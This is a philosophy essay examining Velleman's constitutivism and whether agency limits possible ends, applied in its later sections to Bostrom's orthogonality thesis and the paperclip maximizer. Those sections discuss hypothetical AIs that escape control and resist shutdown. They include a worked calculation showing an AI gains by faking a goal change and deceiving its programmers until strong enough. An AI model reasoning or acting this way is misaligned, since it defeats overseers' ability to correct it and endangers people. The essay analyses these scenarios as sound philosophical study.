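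Boswell takes such cases to show that when someone acts for a reason, the act must be intelligible to him, not merely to an observer or a psychoanalyst. He thinks the guise of the good can explain why. An act is intelligible to the person doing it when, and because, he sees some particular kind of good in it, such as pleasure, honour or winning a game. Dave had only the thought that he should kneel. Velleman could agree that the act was unintelligible to Dave, but he would say this was because Dave couldn't explain it.

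Another of Boswell's examples, taken from Clark, separates the two accounts better. A man is spray-painting his left shoe. He explains that this will make it slightly heavier than the right one, and he doesn't understand why anyone would want a further explanation. He knows what he wants and how the paint will achieve it, yet his explanation seems incomplete. His behavior would no longer be puzzling if he said that it was performance art, or that someone was about to weigh his shoes in a game.

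Kieran Setiya doubts that people become easier to understand when we learn that they see their acts as good. Suppose a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Setiya thinks we understand her no better if we add that she regards this as a reason to drink coffee. Boswell answers that she hasn't mentioned any particular good. If she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, she has a strange view of honour, but we can see what she is trying to do.

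This reply makes the evaluative standard more lenient than it first seemed. The standard restricts what a person can see in an end, but a strange enough theory could connect almost any end with something good. A man who counts grass because he thinks God wants someone to notice every blade has an intelligible end, even though he will spend his life doing exactly what the man who just wants to count does. So the standard would exclude an obsession only if the person had no belief connecting it with something good.

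Boswell warns that the guise of the good would become trivial if we avoided choosing between the standards by saying that to see an act as good is simply to find it intelligible. Even an opponent like Setiya could then accept the doctrine, and explain intelligibility as the agent's having a causal explanation of what he does. Conversely, if "making sense" meant "seeming good", Velleman's theory would become a version of the doctrine he rejects.

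### What a person could want

Velleman could say that the shoe painter baffles people only because his desire is isolated, like the radio man's. The painter might seem less puzzling if he had spent ten years making left-hand things heavier than right-hand things, approved of doing so, and thought of himself as that sort of man. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, argues that this would make him more puzzling. She takes up Michael Smith's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. Learning that he has always had the yen doesn't make him any easier to understand when he drinks it, and learning that he identifies with the yen makes him more baffling.

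Yao ties intelligibility to how people respond to one another. They may resent or criticise a man who does something cruel for a motive they understand, but if they can't understand the motive, they tend to manage him, study him or keep their distance. She takes this contrast from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. The difference doesn't depend on self-control. A man may lay out his green books carefully, and be able to stop whenever he likes, without anyone understanding why he does it. An artist who can't stop to eat or sleep may be much easier to understand.

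She concludes that there are limits to what human beings can intelligibly desire, but she doesn't think goodness determines them. People want things for being shiny or huge, and they can grow more discerning about charm in conversation without ever thinking charm is good. She proposes that a human desire is intelligible if its object has some quality that human beings naturally find attractive. She calls things with no such quality "adesirable", and her examples include drinking paint, rubbing one's face along the northeast sides of buildings, and endlessly counting blades of grass.

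Rawls's man might protest that he enjoys counting. But Yao considers a woman who is excited at the prospect of covering her roof with green books and distressed if anyone stops her, and thinks that knowing about these feelings does very little to make the woman intelligible. This seems too strict. Many people can't see what trainspotters get from writing down locomotive numbers, but once they accept that trainspotters enjoy it, they usually stop worrying about it.

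Resentment is also less closely tied to intelligibility than Yao needs. Suppose Rawls's man tramples his neighbour's tulips to reach a lawn he hasn't counted. She will resent him and expect an apology because she can see that he disregarded her tulips, even if she has no idea why anyone would want to count grass.

Yao may be right about how people understand one another, but Velleman is asking whether an agent understands himself. The paint-drinker's wholehearted approval makes him more alarming to his friends, but it needn't make him puzzled by his own behaviour. Yao's limit also comes from what attracts human beings, so it wouldn't apply to an agent of another kind.

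Yao's limit also excludes the wrong people from a moral point of view, because it rules out a harmless man in a park but not a genocidal Nazi officer. She distinguishes the adesirable from the undesirable. Aristotle's examples of "beastly" desires include plucking out hairs and eating dirt, and she thinks such desires may not reflect badly on a person's character. But she agrees with Anscombe that people can understand the officer's desires, because a human being could plausibly, though mistakenly, think genocide good.

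### An emperor without vanity

The most extreme monstrous end in this literature belongs to Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who aims to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no logical mistakes and has no other aim that conflicts with this one. In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), his essay on Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard uses him to argue against the hope that consistency alone will lead people to morality. Caligula is a coherent eccentric, and so is Rawls's man if his values are equally consistent.

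*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) explains that philosophers disagree about Caligula in predictable ways. Kantians say no such agent could exist. Humeans, who base a person's reasons on what he happens to value, say he could exist and could have reason to torture people. Realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values, say he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. On this point, Velleman's concessive view is closer to the Humean view than its Kantian name suggests, because he accepts that a wrongdoer may have most reason to do wrong.

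Sharon Street, a Humean in this sense, argues that coherent eccentrics are possible but far stranger than they first seem (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). If so, people who feel sure that such an agent must be making a mistake may not have imagined him properly.

The historical Caligula, if his biographers were fair to him, enjoyed frightening people and being obeyed. Gibbard's Caligula wants only that others suffer as much as possible. Apart from this goal, he would be more like the conscientious director of a large charity than like a sadist. He should be willing to give up his throne to a more efficient torturer, and to die unnoticed, if that would increase the total suffering. He might even pay for doctors so that his victims lived longer.

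Street's title refers to an example of Derek Parfit's. A man cares about his whole future in the ordinary way, except for what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. As Chappell describes Street's treatment of the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), if the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he minds the agony, then on Monday he has to work against the person he will be the next day, perhaps by paying a surgeon in advance and telling him to ignore any pleas. Chappell thinks that such a change in fundamental preferences complicates the example, and he suggests another reading.

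On the reading with the weekly war, Velleman's theory does count against the man. He can predict his changes of heart, but he can't make a plan on Monday and rely on himself to carry it out willingly on Tuesday. This problem comes from the conflict between his aims, whatever they are, so it doesn't arise for Caligula, who has the same aim every day.

Street's point helps Velleman in another way. It seems outrageous that Caligula could have good reason to torture people, but this matters much less if nobody remotely like him has ever lived. That is some comfort about human beings, but it doesn't make Caligula's end unintelligible, because a person can be extremely strange to others and still understand himself perfectly well.

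### Where a limit could come from

This leaves Velleman with a dilemma. If making sense requires a person to have an end in which he can see some plausible good, then the man who just wants to count grass fails, but he fails by a standard of value. One could say that counting grass isn't worth a life without mentioning self-understanding. Velleman also can't easily accept this requirement, since he argued that Satan and the man in despair can do what makes sense without caring about the good.

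If making sense requires only that an agent's psychology explain what he does, then the grass-counter and Caligula both pass, perhaps more easily than most people. A woman who loves her children, her work and her garden will sometimes wonder why she spent Sunday at the office, but a man who cares only about grass has no competing loves to make him wonder. Velleman already had trouble with the villain who would become less explicable if he reformed, and these agents have even less in their lives that could make their conduct puzzling to them.

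Yao shows that the alternatives aren't quite exhaustive, because human nature could limit what makes sense even if value doesn't. But that limit would still come from human nature rather than from the aim at intelligibility. It would apply only to human beings, and it would exclude some pointless ends but allow many cruel ones.

Relying on value has its own problem. In a passage that *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes, Street argues that if there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone cares about, then we are probably as hopeless at recognising them as Caligula and the grass-counter are. She compares us to people who assume, without evidence, that they have won a lottery. Chappell replies that we give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how lotteries work, and that nothing similar obliges us to give every possible system of values the same chance. This is a fair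 reply, and most people will feel entitled to be more confident that agony is bad than that grass needs counting. But their confidence comes from their views about agony and grass, and the grass-counter could understand himself as well as they understand themselves and still disagree.

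## Agents whose ends reject making sense

The grass-counter and Caligula have strange ends, but they do not object to making sense. The aim at intelligibility should be more likely to rule out the end of someone who objects to intelligibility itself, because on Velleman's view that person would be working against an aim that no agent can lack.

Even so, wanting to make no sense isn't obviously self-defeating. In a passage that Clark quotes from *How We Get Along*, Velleman compares self-understanding to efficiency, which people can pursue only while pursuing something else. A man who wants to waste an afternoon can do so efficiently, by turning off his phone and putting up his hammock by noon. Someone might likewise want to make no sense and go about it in a way he understands perfectly well.

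Velleman could say that such a person doesn't really act, that he acts badly, or that he has an unusual picture of himself, which makes his conduct explicable after all.

### The accountant on the wrong bus

Rees argues that not all agents aim to make sense, and she bases her case on people who deliberately act out of character. Suppose a cautious accountant has taken the same bus to work for eleven years. One day she takes a different bus to a seaside town she has never wanted to see. The trip doesn't fit her picture of herself at all, and her colleagues are as surprised as she is.

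In his reply to Clark, Velleman writes that someone whose movements aren't aimed at intelligibility isn't acting. This is hard to believe of the accountant, who read the timetable, paid the fare and changed at the right stop. Velleman's 2004 reply to the philosopher Al Mele is less strict. Velleman says there that paradigm cases fix the meaning of "action", and that how closely behaviour must resemble them depends on the context. The bus ride might then be an action, though a less than full-blooded one. But if people can plan, pay and travel without aiming at intelligibility, that aim doesn't govern everything we ordinarily call acting.

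Perhaps she acts, but badly. Hazlett takes Velleman's view to imply that spontaneous, inexplicable action tends to be bad as action. Taking the usual bus would have made more sense, so she chose the worse option by the one standard every agent is supposed to share. But she could accept this mild criticism and still think Thursday was her best day in years.

The most natural answer for Velleman is that she was sick of being predictable. Her restlessness would then explain the trip, much as despair explained the smashed crockery. But the restlessness has to be real, and she can't acquire it by deciding halfway there that she is adventurous.

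But restlessness explains only why she did something unusual. Shaving her head or giving away her piano would have been just as out of character, so the aim at intelligibility doesn't help her choose among them. Or perhaps she wasn't restless and just felt like getting on when the other bus came. Velleman could accept that whim as an explanation and so count the accountant as an agent. But he agrees that anyone who acts has some motive, so every deliberate act would then make sense, and an act would need little more than some inclination behind it to meet his requirement. If he rejects the whim, then skipping down an empty corridor isn't fully an action either.

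### Containing multitudes

Moral philosophers have long argued about the amoralist, who understands moral considerations but is unmoved by them. In a footnote, Hazlett imagines a parallel figure, the "arationalist", who does not care about making sense. His model is the poet Walt Whitman, who is vast and contains multitudes. Hazlett adds that Velleman is right to deny that inconsistency and ambivalence are always vices.

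Being content with inconsistency is different from being indifferent to making sense. A man who preaches thrift and bets his wages on horses may cheerfully admit that he contradicts himself, but he can still explain the preaching by his upbringing and the betting by his love of a gamble. Whitman also explains why he contradicts himself when he says that he contains multitudes.

So a man who is content to be inconsistent still acts, and he needn't act badly. His self-conception is just broad enough to include the inconsistency. A self-conception that broad, however, can accommodate almost anything. Velleman thought the lazy man who condemns laziness would understand himself better if he reformed. But if the man honestly thinks of himself as having contradictory sides, his conflict no longer puzzles him, and he loses that reason to reform.

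Real indifference to making sense is harder to assess. Hazlett describes unwrapping a bagel and taking a bite because he is hungry. Eating it makes sense, but he isn't trying to do something that makes sense. Velleman answers a similar worry from Schapiro by saying that the drive toward self-understanding works largely without our noticing it, and he calls practical reasoning "the conscious tip of this unconscious iceberg." A man may therefore say that he doesn't care about making sense while the drive still guides him. If he found himself unwrapping a second bagel when he was already full, he would probably stop and ask himself what he was doing.

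Velleman holds that if the man really lacked the drive, reasons for acting wouldn't apply to him, and he would make no mistake by ignoring them. If his indifference is only superficial, he may satisfy the aim without knowing it. The aim therefore doesn't count against the arationalist in either case.

### A utilitarian who finds the aim arbitrary

Other people care a great deal about reasons but think that reasons have little to do with self-understanding. Suppose a doctor is a utilitarian who believes that only effects on welfare give anyone a reason to act. She gives half her salary to a charity that distributes bednets. On Velleman's theory, she has reason to give because her convictions make giving intelligible. The doctor would consider this irrelevant, because she thinks her reason to give is that the nets keep children alive.

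Her attitude matters because Velleman claims that the aim validates itself. In 2004 he conceded that people needn't approve of their drive to understand merely because they can't withdraw from it, and he asked what gives the drive rational authority as well as the power to move them. He answered that adopting norms makes people easier for themselves to understand, because being openly for some things and against others gives them a general description to live up to. So doing what makes sense leads people to adopt making sense as a norm, and the process "affirms itself."

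The objection is that the doctor's reasoning can lead her the other way:

1. If Velleman is right, the correct attitude for her to take toward any proposed standard for reasons is the one that makes most sense for her to take.
2. She thinks of herself as someone for whom only welfare counts.
3. Whether an act fits her picture of herself is not, as such, a question about welfare.
4. So it makes most sense for her to regard self-understanding as an arbitrary standard for what she has reason to do.
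5. By following the aim correctly, she has concluded that it is unjustified.

Velleman's own *Practical Reflection* partly supports this argument. He wrote there that people who think of themselves as consequentialists, judging acts only by their results, will reject other kinds of reasons as ones it makes no sense for them to consider. The doctor may still value self-understanding as a means, since a muddled doctor helps fewer patients. But she could value coffee as a means too, and that wouldn't make coffee the source of her reasons.

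She plainly acts, and by Velleman's standard she acts well. Her self-conception isn't very unusual. Velleman can reply that she is wrong about what makes her reasons into reasons, because he thinks considerations can influence people as reasons even when people don't think of them that way. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the aim doesn't govern her. But it doesn't show that the aim validates itself, since she has reasoned correctly and still rejects the aim.

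Velleman's theory may face a further problem. He agrees with Williams that a reason must be able to engage a motive that the agent has or could reach by sound deliberation. Many philosophers who accept this add that a motive gives no reasons to someone who disowns it, as an addict may disown her craving. If the doctor disowns the aim at self-understanding, then on this view it gives her no reasons, but on Velleman's theory all her reasons depend on it.

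Velleman denies that anyone can be detached from the aim the way one can be detached from an allergy to cats. He compares the understanding to the point between your eyes from which you see. You can look at that point in a mirror, but you are still looking from it. The comparison is persuasive that the doctor cannot reflect without the aim, but not that she must endorse it.

Still, the doctor is less alienated from the aim than the addict is from her craving. The addict fights her craving, whereas the doctor relies on the aim all day and objects only when a philosopher tells her that it is the source of her reasons. If the aim shapes all her deliberation, her objection might also require her to doubt her utilitarianism, and it isn't clear whether such general doubt would make sense for someone like her.

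The doctor questions the standard that comes with being an agent, but David Enoch asks why anyone should be an agent at all. You have no reason to make the best move in chess if the building is about to collapse, and Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise bind only those with a reason to be agents. He asks why we shouldn't instead be "shmagents", who are very similar to agents but lack the aim. Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) develops Velleman's reply that the question is ambiguous. An agent who asks it is asking an ordinary practical question, such as whether to have a general anaesthetic or jump on a grenade to save her comrades. The aim can give her reasons, sometimes including reasons to end her agency. A non-agent can't intelligibly ask for reasons, because only creatures that can act on reasoning have any. Silverstein adds that the aim needs no validation, even from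 itself, because to be a reason is just to be suitably related to it. If he is right, Velleman doesn't need to show that the doctor would approve of the aim. But this depends on Velleman having found the right aim, and Leffler has revived the worry by imagining beings who lack it but still seem to deliberate and give reasons for what they do.

### Shrimp Alfredo and the general aim

Clark grants Velleman's account of reasons but doubts that it gives all agents a common aim. He compares acting with searching. Anyone searching for her keys must want to find them, and anyone searching for a dog must want to find the dog. It doesn't follow that there is something every searcher wants to find, or that searchers have a general desire to locate objects. Someone with that desire might pick the world's largest frying pan and go looking for it just to find something, whereas most people search only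 for things they need or want.

Clark then imagines making shrimp Alfredo while sighing without noticing it. On Velleman's theory, the cooking is an action because Clark is trying to make sense of what he does with the shrimp, and the sighing is mere behaviour. But Clark could have this aim when cooking the shrimp without any general aim of doing only what he understands. So Whitman could want each thing he did to make sense by itself without having such an aim for his conduct in general.

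Velleman replies that the aim applies to whatever the agent is considering, and that Clark has added a restriction to the theory. Before Clark settled on shrimp, he was trying to do whichever of his options made more sense, and had no aim concerning shrimp in particular. An aim limited to shrimp couldn't have helped him choose. Searching is different, because someone who is still wondering whether to look for a dog may have no aim yet about finding it.

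The reply shows that the aim has to cover all the options in a given choice, but not quite that the same aim has to be present in every choice. A cook deciding between shrimp and soup needs some way of comparing the two, but she might compare two job offers by another standard.

Velleman also argues that we should expect a general aim if people's drive to understand themselves is an application of their drive to understand the world. This is a good reason to expect the aim in human beings. Clark suggests that Velleman might claim only that people can't help seeking to understand themselves, except when they are asleep, daydreaming or absorbed in some activity. But then another kind of agent might lack the aim without being any less of an agent.

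### What agency as such excludes

Even if all agents aim at intelligibility, that aim might permit almost any way of living. Velleman's account of reasons isn't a tautology, but that doesn't show that it rules much out.

Walden takes up this charge of vacuity in his paper on the philosopher Elijah Millgram. He notes that critics who accuse constitutivists of trading on two senses of "agency" can refute only one argument at a time, so a better argument may always turn up. Millgram tries to settle the matter more generally by suggesting that actions, like games, may have no feature in common. He also compares action with programming. People keep inventing new ways to write programs, so it would be foolish to think that programs must by nature be written in COBOL, an early programming language. Millgram thinks people can similarly reprogram themselves for one specialised way of life after another.

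Walden answers that this ability would itself belong to the nature of human agency, so Millgram hasn't shown that agency has no nature. He thinks agency is more like art. Artists keep changing what art is, but they can't make just anything count as art, because an audience has to be able to recognise it. In the same way, a person can become a milkman or a mathematician, or invent some variation on an existing role, but he can't become a "Mayan Space Milkshake", because nothing he did would count as living like one.

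This limit excludes only what nobody could do anyway. Walden thinks that people who find new ways to live can always challenge more substantial limits, such as an aim at self-understanding. The accountant might be making such a challenge if she kept taking strange buses. Walden hopes that agents are at least committed to taking part in this dispute, and so to giving other people some standing in how they live, though he offers only a sketch of how this might support morality. Other people could refuse to go along with the accountant's new life, but according to Walden they would be relying on their own views about what is good or bad, sensible or silly, and couldn't settle the matter by telling her that her new life is contrary to the nature of agency.

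## The paperclip maximizer and the orthogonality thesis

A better-known counterpart to the grass-counter is Bostrom's imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a paper he published in 2003. The AI's builders presumably just wanted paperclips. As it improves itself, it learns metallurgy, finance and persuasion because these help it make more paperclips. Eventually it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including its builders. It isn't hostile to them, but it has no goal that would lead it to spare them.

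Making paperclips well doesn't require wanting them for their own sake. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supposes that an alien credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. They would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An AI that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning without the alien's offer.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and it doesn't predict that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer. He notes that someone who knew how to make an agent superintelligent might still find it hard to give it a chosen goal. He also allows exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and an agent can be said to have a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions.

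In 2012 Bostrom thought an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human values. He argued that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. His claim about ease of building was never part of the orthogonality thesis, and it looks less certain now that the leading systems learn from human writing and readily take on human characters.

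### If reason itself can motivate

The thesis is easiest to accept for someone who agrees with David Hume that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. On that view, no discovery about right and wrong could stop the paperclip maximizer unless it already wanted to do right. But Bostrom denies that his thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, so that anyone who fully grasped that killing is wrong would feel some reluctance to kill, the AI might want paperclips so strongly that the reluctance made no difference. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming the belief. Or its makers might have built it so differently from a human being that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires.

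Bostrom says something similar about objective moral facts. Even if every fully rational agent would understand and obey them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out many of the combinations that Bostrom allows. They would if intelligence brought moral understanding with it. But by "intelligence" Bostrom means only instrumental skill, and someone would have to show that this skill brings such understanding. He uses the word so narrowly because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a demanding standard of rationality might still be very powerful.

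### Agents that could exist

Armstrong thinks Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally, so in *General Purpose Intelligence* he defends a narrower one. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient could hardly have become very efficient. Armstrong claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't try to show that an agent would keep its goal as it grew more intelligent.

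Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. Its method is the same whether the reward comes from curing diseases or from making paperclips. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so he then imagines a similar agent that has unlimited resources and wants paperclips. This agent tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. If it could succeed, an AI of the kind Bostrom describes is possible. It doesn't matter that the designer can't exist, because the question is only whether there is such a design.

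Armstrong answers the possible objection that the designer would fail by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must claim about some goal. They must claim that no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive could not build one. They must even claim that a wealthy society determined to achieve the goal couldn't do so, if we think of the society as a single agent.

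This last example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a society that made paperclips to stop a powerful being from destroying it would want them only as a means of survival. The claim about training is harder to reject, since it would be odd if training could make a machine excellent at producing paperclips for a bonus but never for their own sake.

Armstrong also points out that some AI designs have a separate slot for the goal, so engineers could replace the goal without changing the planning. For designs without such a slot, he argues that if people can build AIs with human-level abilities, they can probably build one with any goal that some human being has had, including the goals of saints, serial killers and self-cannibals.

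Armstrong's definition of a goal is undemanding, though. An agent has a goal, roughly, if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so even a thermostat might have one. A constitutivist could therefore accept most of what he says about efficient machines and still claim that a real agent, which acts for reasons and understands what it is doing, couldn't have just any end.

### The objection from agency

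Put as an argument against Bostrom, the claim runs as follows:

1. Anything that acts in the full sense aims to do what is intelligible to it.
2. Nothing with this aim could have certain final ends, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI would act in the full sense.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent AI could not have those ends, and some combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible.

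To refute the orthogonality thesis, the second premise has to exclude many final ends. Bostrom says only that "more or less" any goal is possible, so his thesis would survive if agency excluded just one or two peculiar ends.

The weakly normative reading gives up this premise. If the aim at intelligibility only lends some support to certain ways of life, an AI can still have the paperclip goal, so the argument fails and the claim about possible agents stands. Velleman's concessive Kantianism has the same result, because calling an agent irrational for having the reasons it has implies that such an agent could exist.

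It isn't even clear that the AI would make less sense to itself than an AI with better goals. Suppose it buys a steel mill, learns Portuguese to negotiate with an ore supplier, and turns down a profitable contract for staples. It can explain all of this by its known motive of making paperclips. But if it shut the mill to protect a nearby village, it would have no idea why it had done so. Like other coherent eccentrics, it is intelligible if that only requires that its motives explain its actions. It would be excluded only if its goals also had to be valuable.

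One could also deny that rational agents have final goals. The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* argues that people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices, which have their own standards for doing well. But it concludes that rational AIs shouldn't have goals, and their builders wouldn't need this advice if such goals were impossible.

### Thinking again about paperclips

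Perhaps an intelligent machine that started out wanting only paperclips would eventually think better of it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that people who fear the paperclip maximizer use "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is plausible only for general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens human existence doesn't follow.

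Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. It is supposed to be able to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop there. If it can reason about being turned off, it ought to be able to consider whether Go is worth playing.

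Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, agrees that the machine could probably question its goal. But being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give it a motive to change it. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually reject it because it would produce fewer. It could argue well that it ought to stop and still carry on. So Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could recognise such questions, but they haven't shown that the answers would motivate it. In any case, they concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

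People sometimes change their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to breathe, which nobody reconsiders. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, which doesn't happen with people.

A paperclip maximizer that also wanted to understand itself, as Velleman's theory says agents do, would have some reason to ask why it wanted paperclips. It could easily find out that it came to want them because its makers rewarded it for making them. This is a better explanation than most people can give of their own ambitions, and it gives the machine no reason to stop. Bostrom allows for an agent that has the further goal of becoming, say, compassionate. That goal would give the agent a reason to revise its other goals, but the machine's wish to understand itself does not.

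Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, goes further than Müller and Cannon. He rejects what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal because doing so would make that goal harder to achieve. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a machine could give up the goal of making paperclips without being irrational, though something would still have to cause the change. Totschnig thinks a better understanding of the world would be enough.

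Part of Totschnig's case concerns what a goal means. He borrows the philosopher Steve Petersen's question of whether something is still a paperclip if the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. A machine that decided it wasn't would have a reason to leave some people and some paper alone. Engineers could avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, but Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. A goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would need reinterpreting today.

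This shows that a machine might do something its makers didn't expect, but not that the result would be any better. The machine could just as well decide that a bent wire is a paperclip even if no one is left to use it.

Totschnig puts more weight on the validity of goals. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal draws its force from some value it is supposed to serve, and that a goal with no such ground is irrelevant. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. But an agent can understand that people ask for such a ground without needing one itself. The grass-counter, for example, may know that others think his counting needs a justification.

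Totschnig adds that on each of the main views about where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will), we should expect a general AI to change its original goal. Velleman's theory is a problem for this claim. It is Kantian in finding the source of reasons in agency itself, but it seems to give a paperclip maximizer no reason to change its goal if it sees itself as a paperclip maximizer.

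He concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superhuman AI are both unfounded. Even if he is right, a machine that gave up making paperclips might choose a goal just as bad for us. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about machines that respond to reasons and have a stable personality. It argues that they could freely refuse a digital "Psychopathy Pill", a change to themselves that would remove their restraint. Their refusal would help only if they had that restraint to begin with.

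### Dangerous without being an agent

A constitutivist can keep the second premise by defining agency more strictly, so that nothing that wants only paperclips counts as an agent. But then the third premise becomes doubtful, because a machine might be very intelligent without being an agent in that sense.

Dung discusses a parallel argument in ethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first assumption, moral realism, and about 41% towards the third, that moral judgement motivates.

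But Dung points out that philosophers who hold that view allow that a professor of ethics could argue well about duty and feel no inclination to do hers. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she has the duty. In the same way, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The theory implies only that the machine didn't mean what it said, which Dung says "is not comforting."

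Learning that the machine wasn't really acting wouldn't help much either. In Velleman's example, catching a falling glass saves it whether or not the catch is a full action. If a machine is dismantling a city, the residents have no reason to care whether the machine understands itself in the way that full agency requires.

Some recent writers doubt that AI systems are agents in a philosopher's sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites Velleman, among others, in suggesting that they lack fundamental features of agency, since they aren't known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally understood them. The paper still opposes developing fully autonomous systems. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) draws on Korsgaard to ask whether an artificial agent maintains and revises its commitments in response to reasons or only executes instructions.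 This may matter a great deal for what we owe the machine, but it matters less for what the machine can do to us, because a machine that only executes instructions could still fill the world with paperclips if it were skilled enough.

The best argument for the third premise is probably that long projects require self-understanding. An AI that plans to open a mine in three years has to predict what it will do in the meantime. So capable planners will probably know a good deal about themselves. But the AI might want this knowledge only because it helps it make paperclips, whereas the aim Velleman describes isn't a means to the agent's other ends. And even if every capable planner did have Velleman's aim, a planner devoted to paperclips could satisfy it.

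### Whether good goals become more likely

A constitutivist could retreat to claiming only that machines that aim to make sense to themselves are less likely to have terrible goals than one would otherwise expect. Bostrom's thesis doesn't contradict this, and it would be good news if true.

Some people expect intelligence and good values to go together for other reasons. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung responds with the example of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for certain results and it learns to get more of the reward. Developers can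 use almost any reward, and systems have become very good at getting pointless ones. Some have found exploits in video games that let them collect points by moving in circles. Dung admits that nobody knows whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce a general ability to solve complex problems. If it couldn't, a very capable machine would have a narrower range of possible goals.

The aim at intelligibility would itself push a machine to change mainly where its motives conflicted, as the scrupulous blackmailer's do. An AI trained both to win customers and to be honest with them might stop exaggerating or stop being honest, depending on which motive was more deeply rooted. The paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, so the aim would not push it to change.

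Pressure could also come from other agents. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximizer that realises its programmers are likely to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but sees that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would know this. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it adds human flourishing to the goal and makes its code easier to read so that people can see the change is real.

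A made-up example shows how a paperclip maximizer could have reason to change its goal. Suppose the AI would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if the programmers left it running, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. If it keeps its goal, it will make 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 tonnes on average. If it visibly changes its goal, the chance rises to 90%, but it would make only half as many paperclips if left running. The average is then 0.9 × 500 = 450 tonnes, so by its present goal, the AI should change.

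But if the AI could pretend to change, pretending would be worth 1,000 tonnes multiplied by the chance that the programmers believe it, so pretending would be better whenever that chance is above 45%. Miller and colleagues likewise say that the AI in their story would have done best to keep its goal and fool everyone until it was strong enough. Their mechanism works only if others can at least partly observe the AI's goal and the AI cares how they will treat it.

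Miller and colleagues use such cases to separate two versions of Bostrom's thesis. Strong orthogonality holds that more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment. Weak orthogonality holds only that more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. They present their story as a counterexample to the strong version and accept the weak one. (Yudkowsky uses "strong" differently, for the claim that a goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of computing how to achieve it.) An AI far more powerful than any other agent has no reason to change its goal for anyone's sake. One that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably change its goal somewhat. Among many equally powerful rivals, it may have to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive.

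This resembles Velleman's pro-moral claim, since both predict that a need for trust will change what agents want. But the AI in the story doesn't care about making sense to itself, and changes its goals only because this will produce more paperclips. So constitutivism isn't needed to explain the pressure to change. That pressure also need not produce good goals. For example, the AI makes itself hate giving in to blackmail, and fierce competition pushes the survivors towards whatever goals help them survive.

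### Characters that developers can train

Finally, how likely a machine is to have good goals depends on the self-conception it starts with, which its developers can partly choose. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the helpful assistant as a privileged character in a trained language model, and reports that researchers have found a second privileged character, which they usually describe as "evil". If so, a single network can support characters with very different aims and presumably much the same abilities. This modestly illustrates orthogonality, though playing a character in conversation isn't the same as having a final goal.

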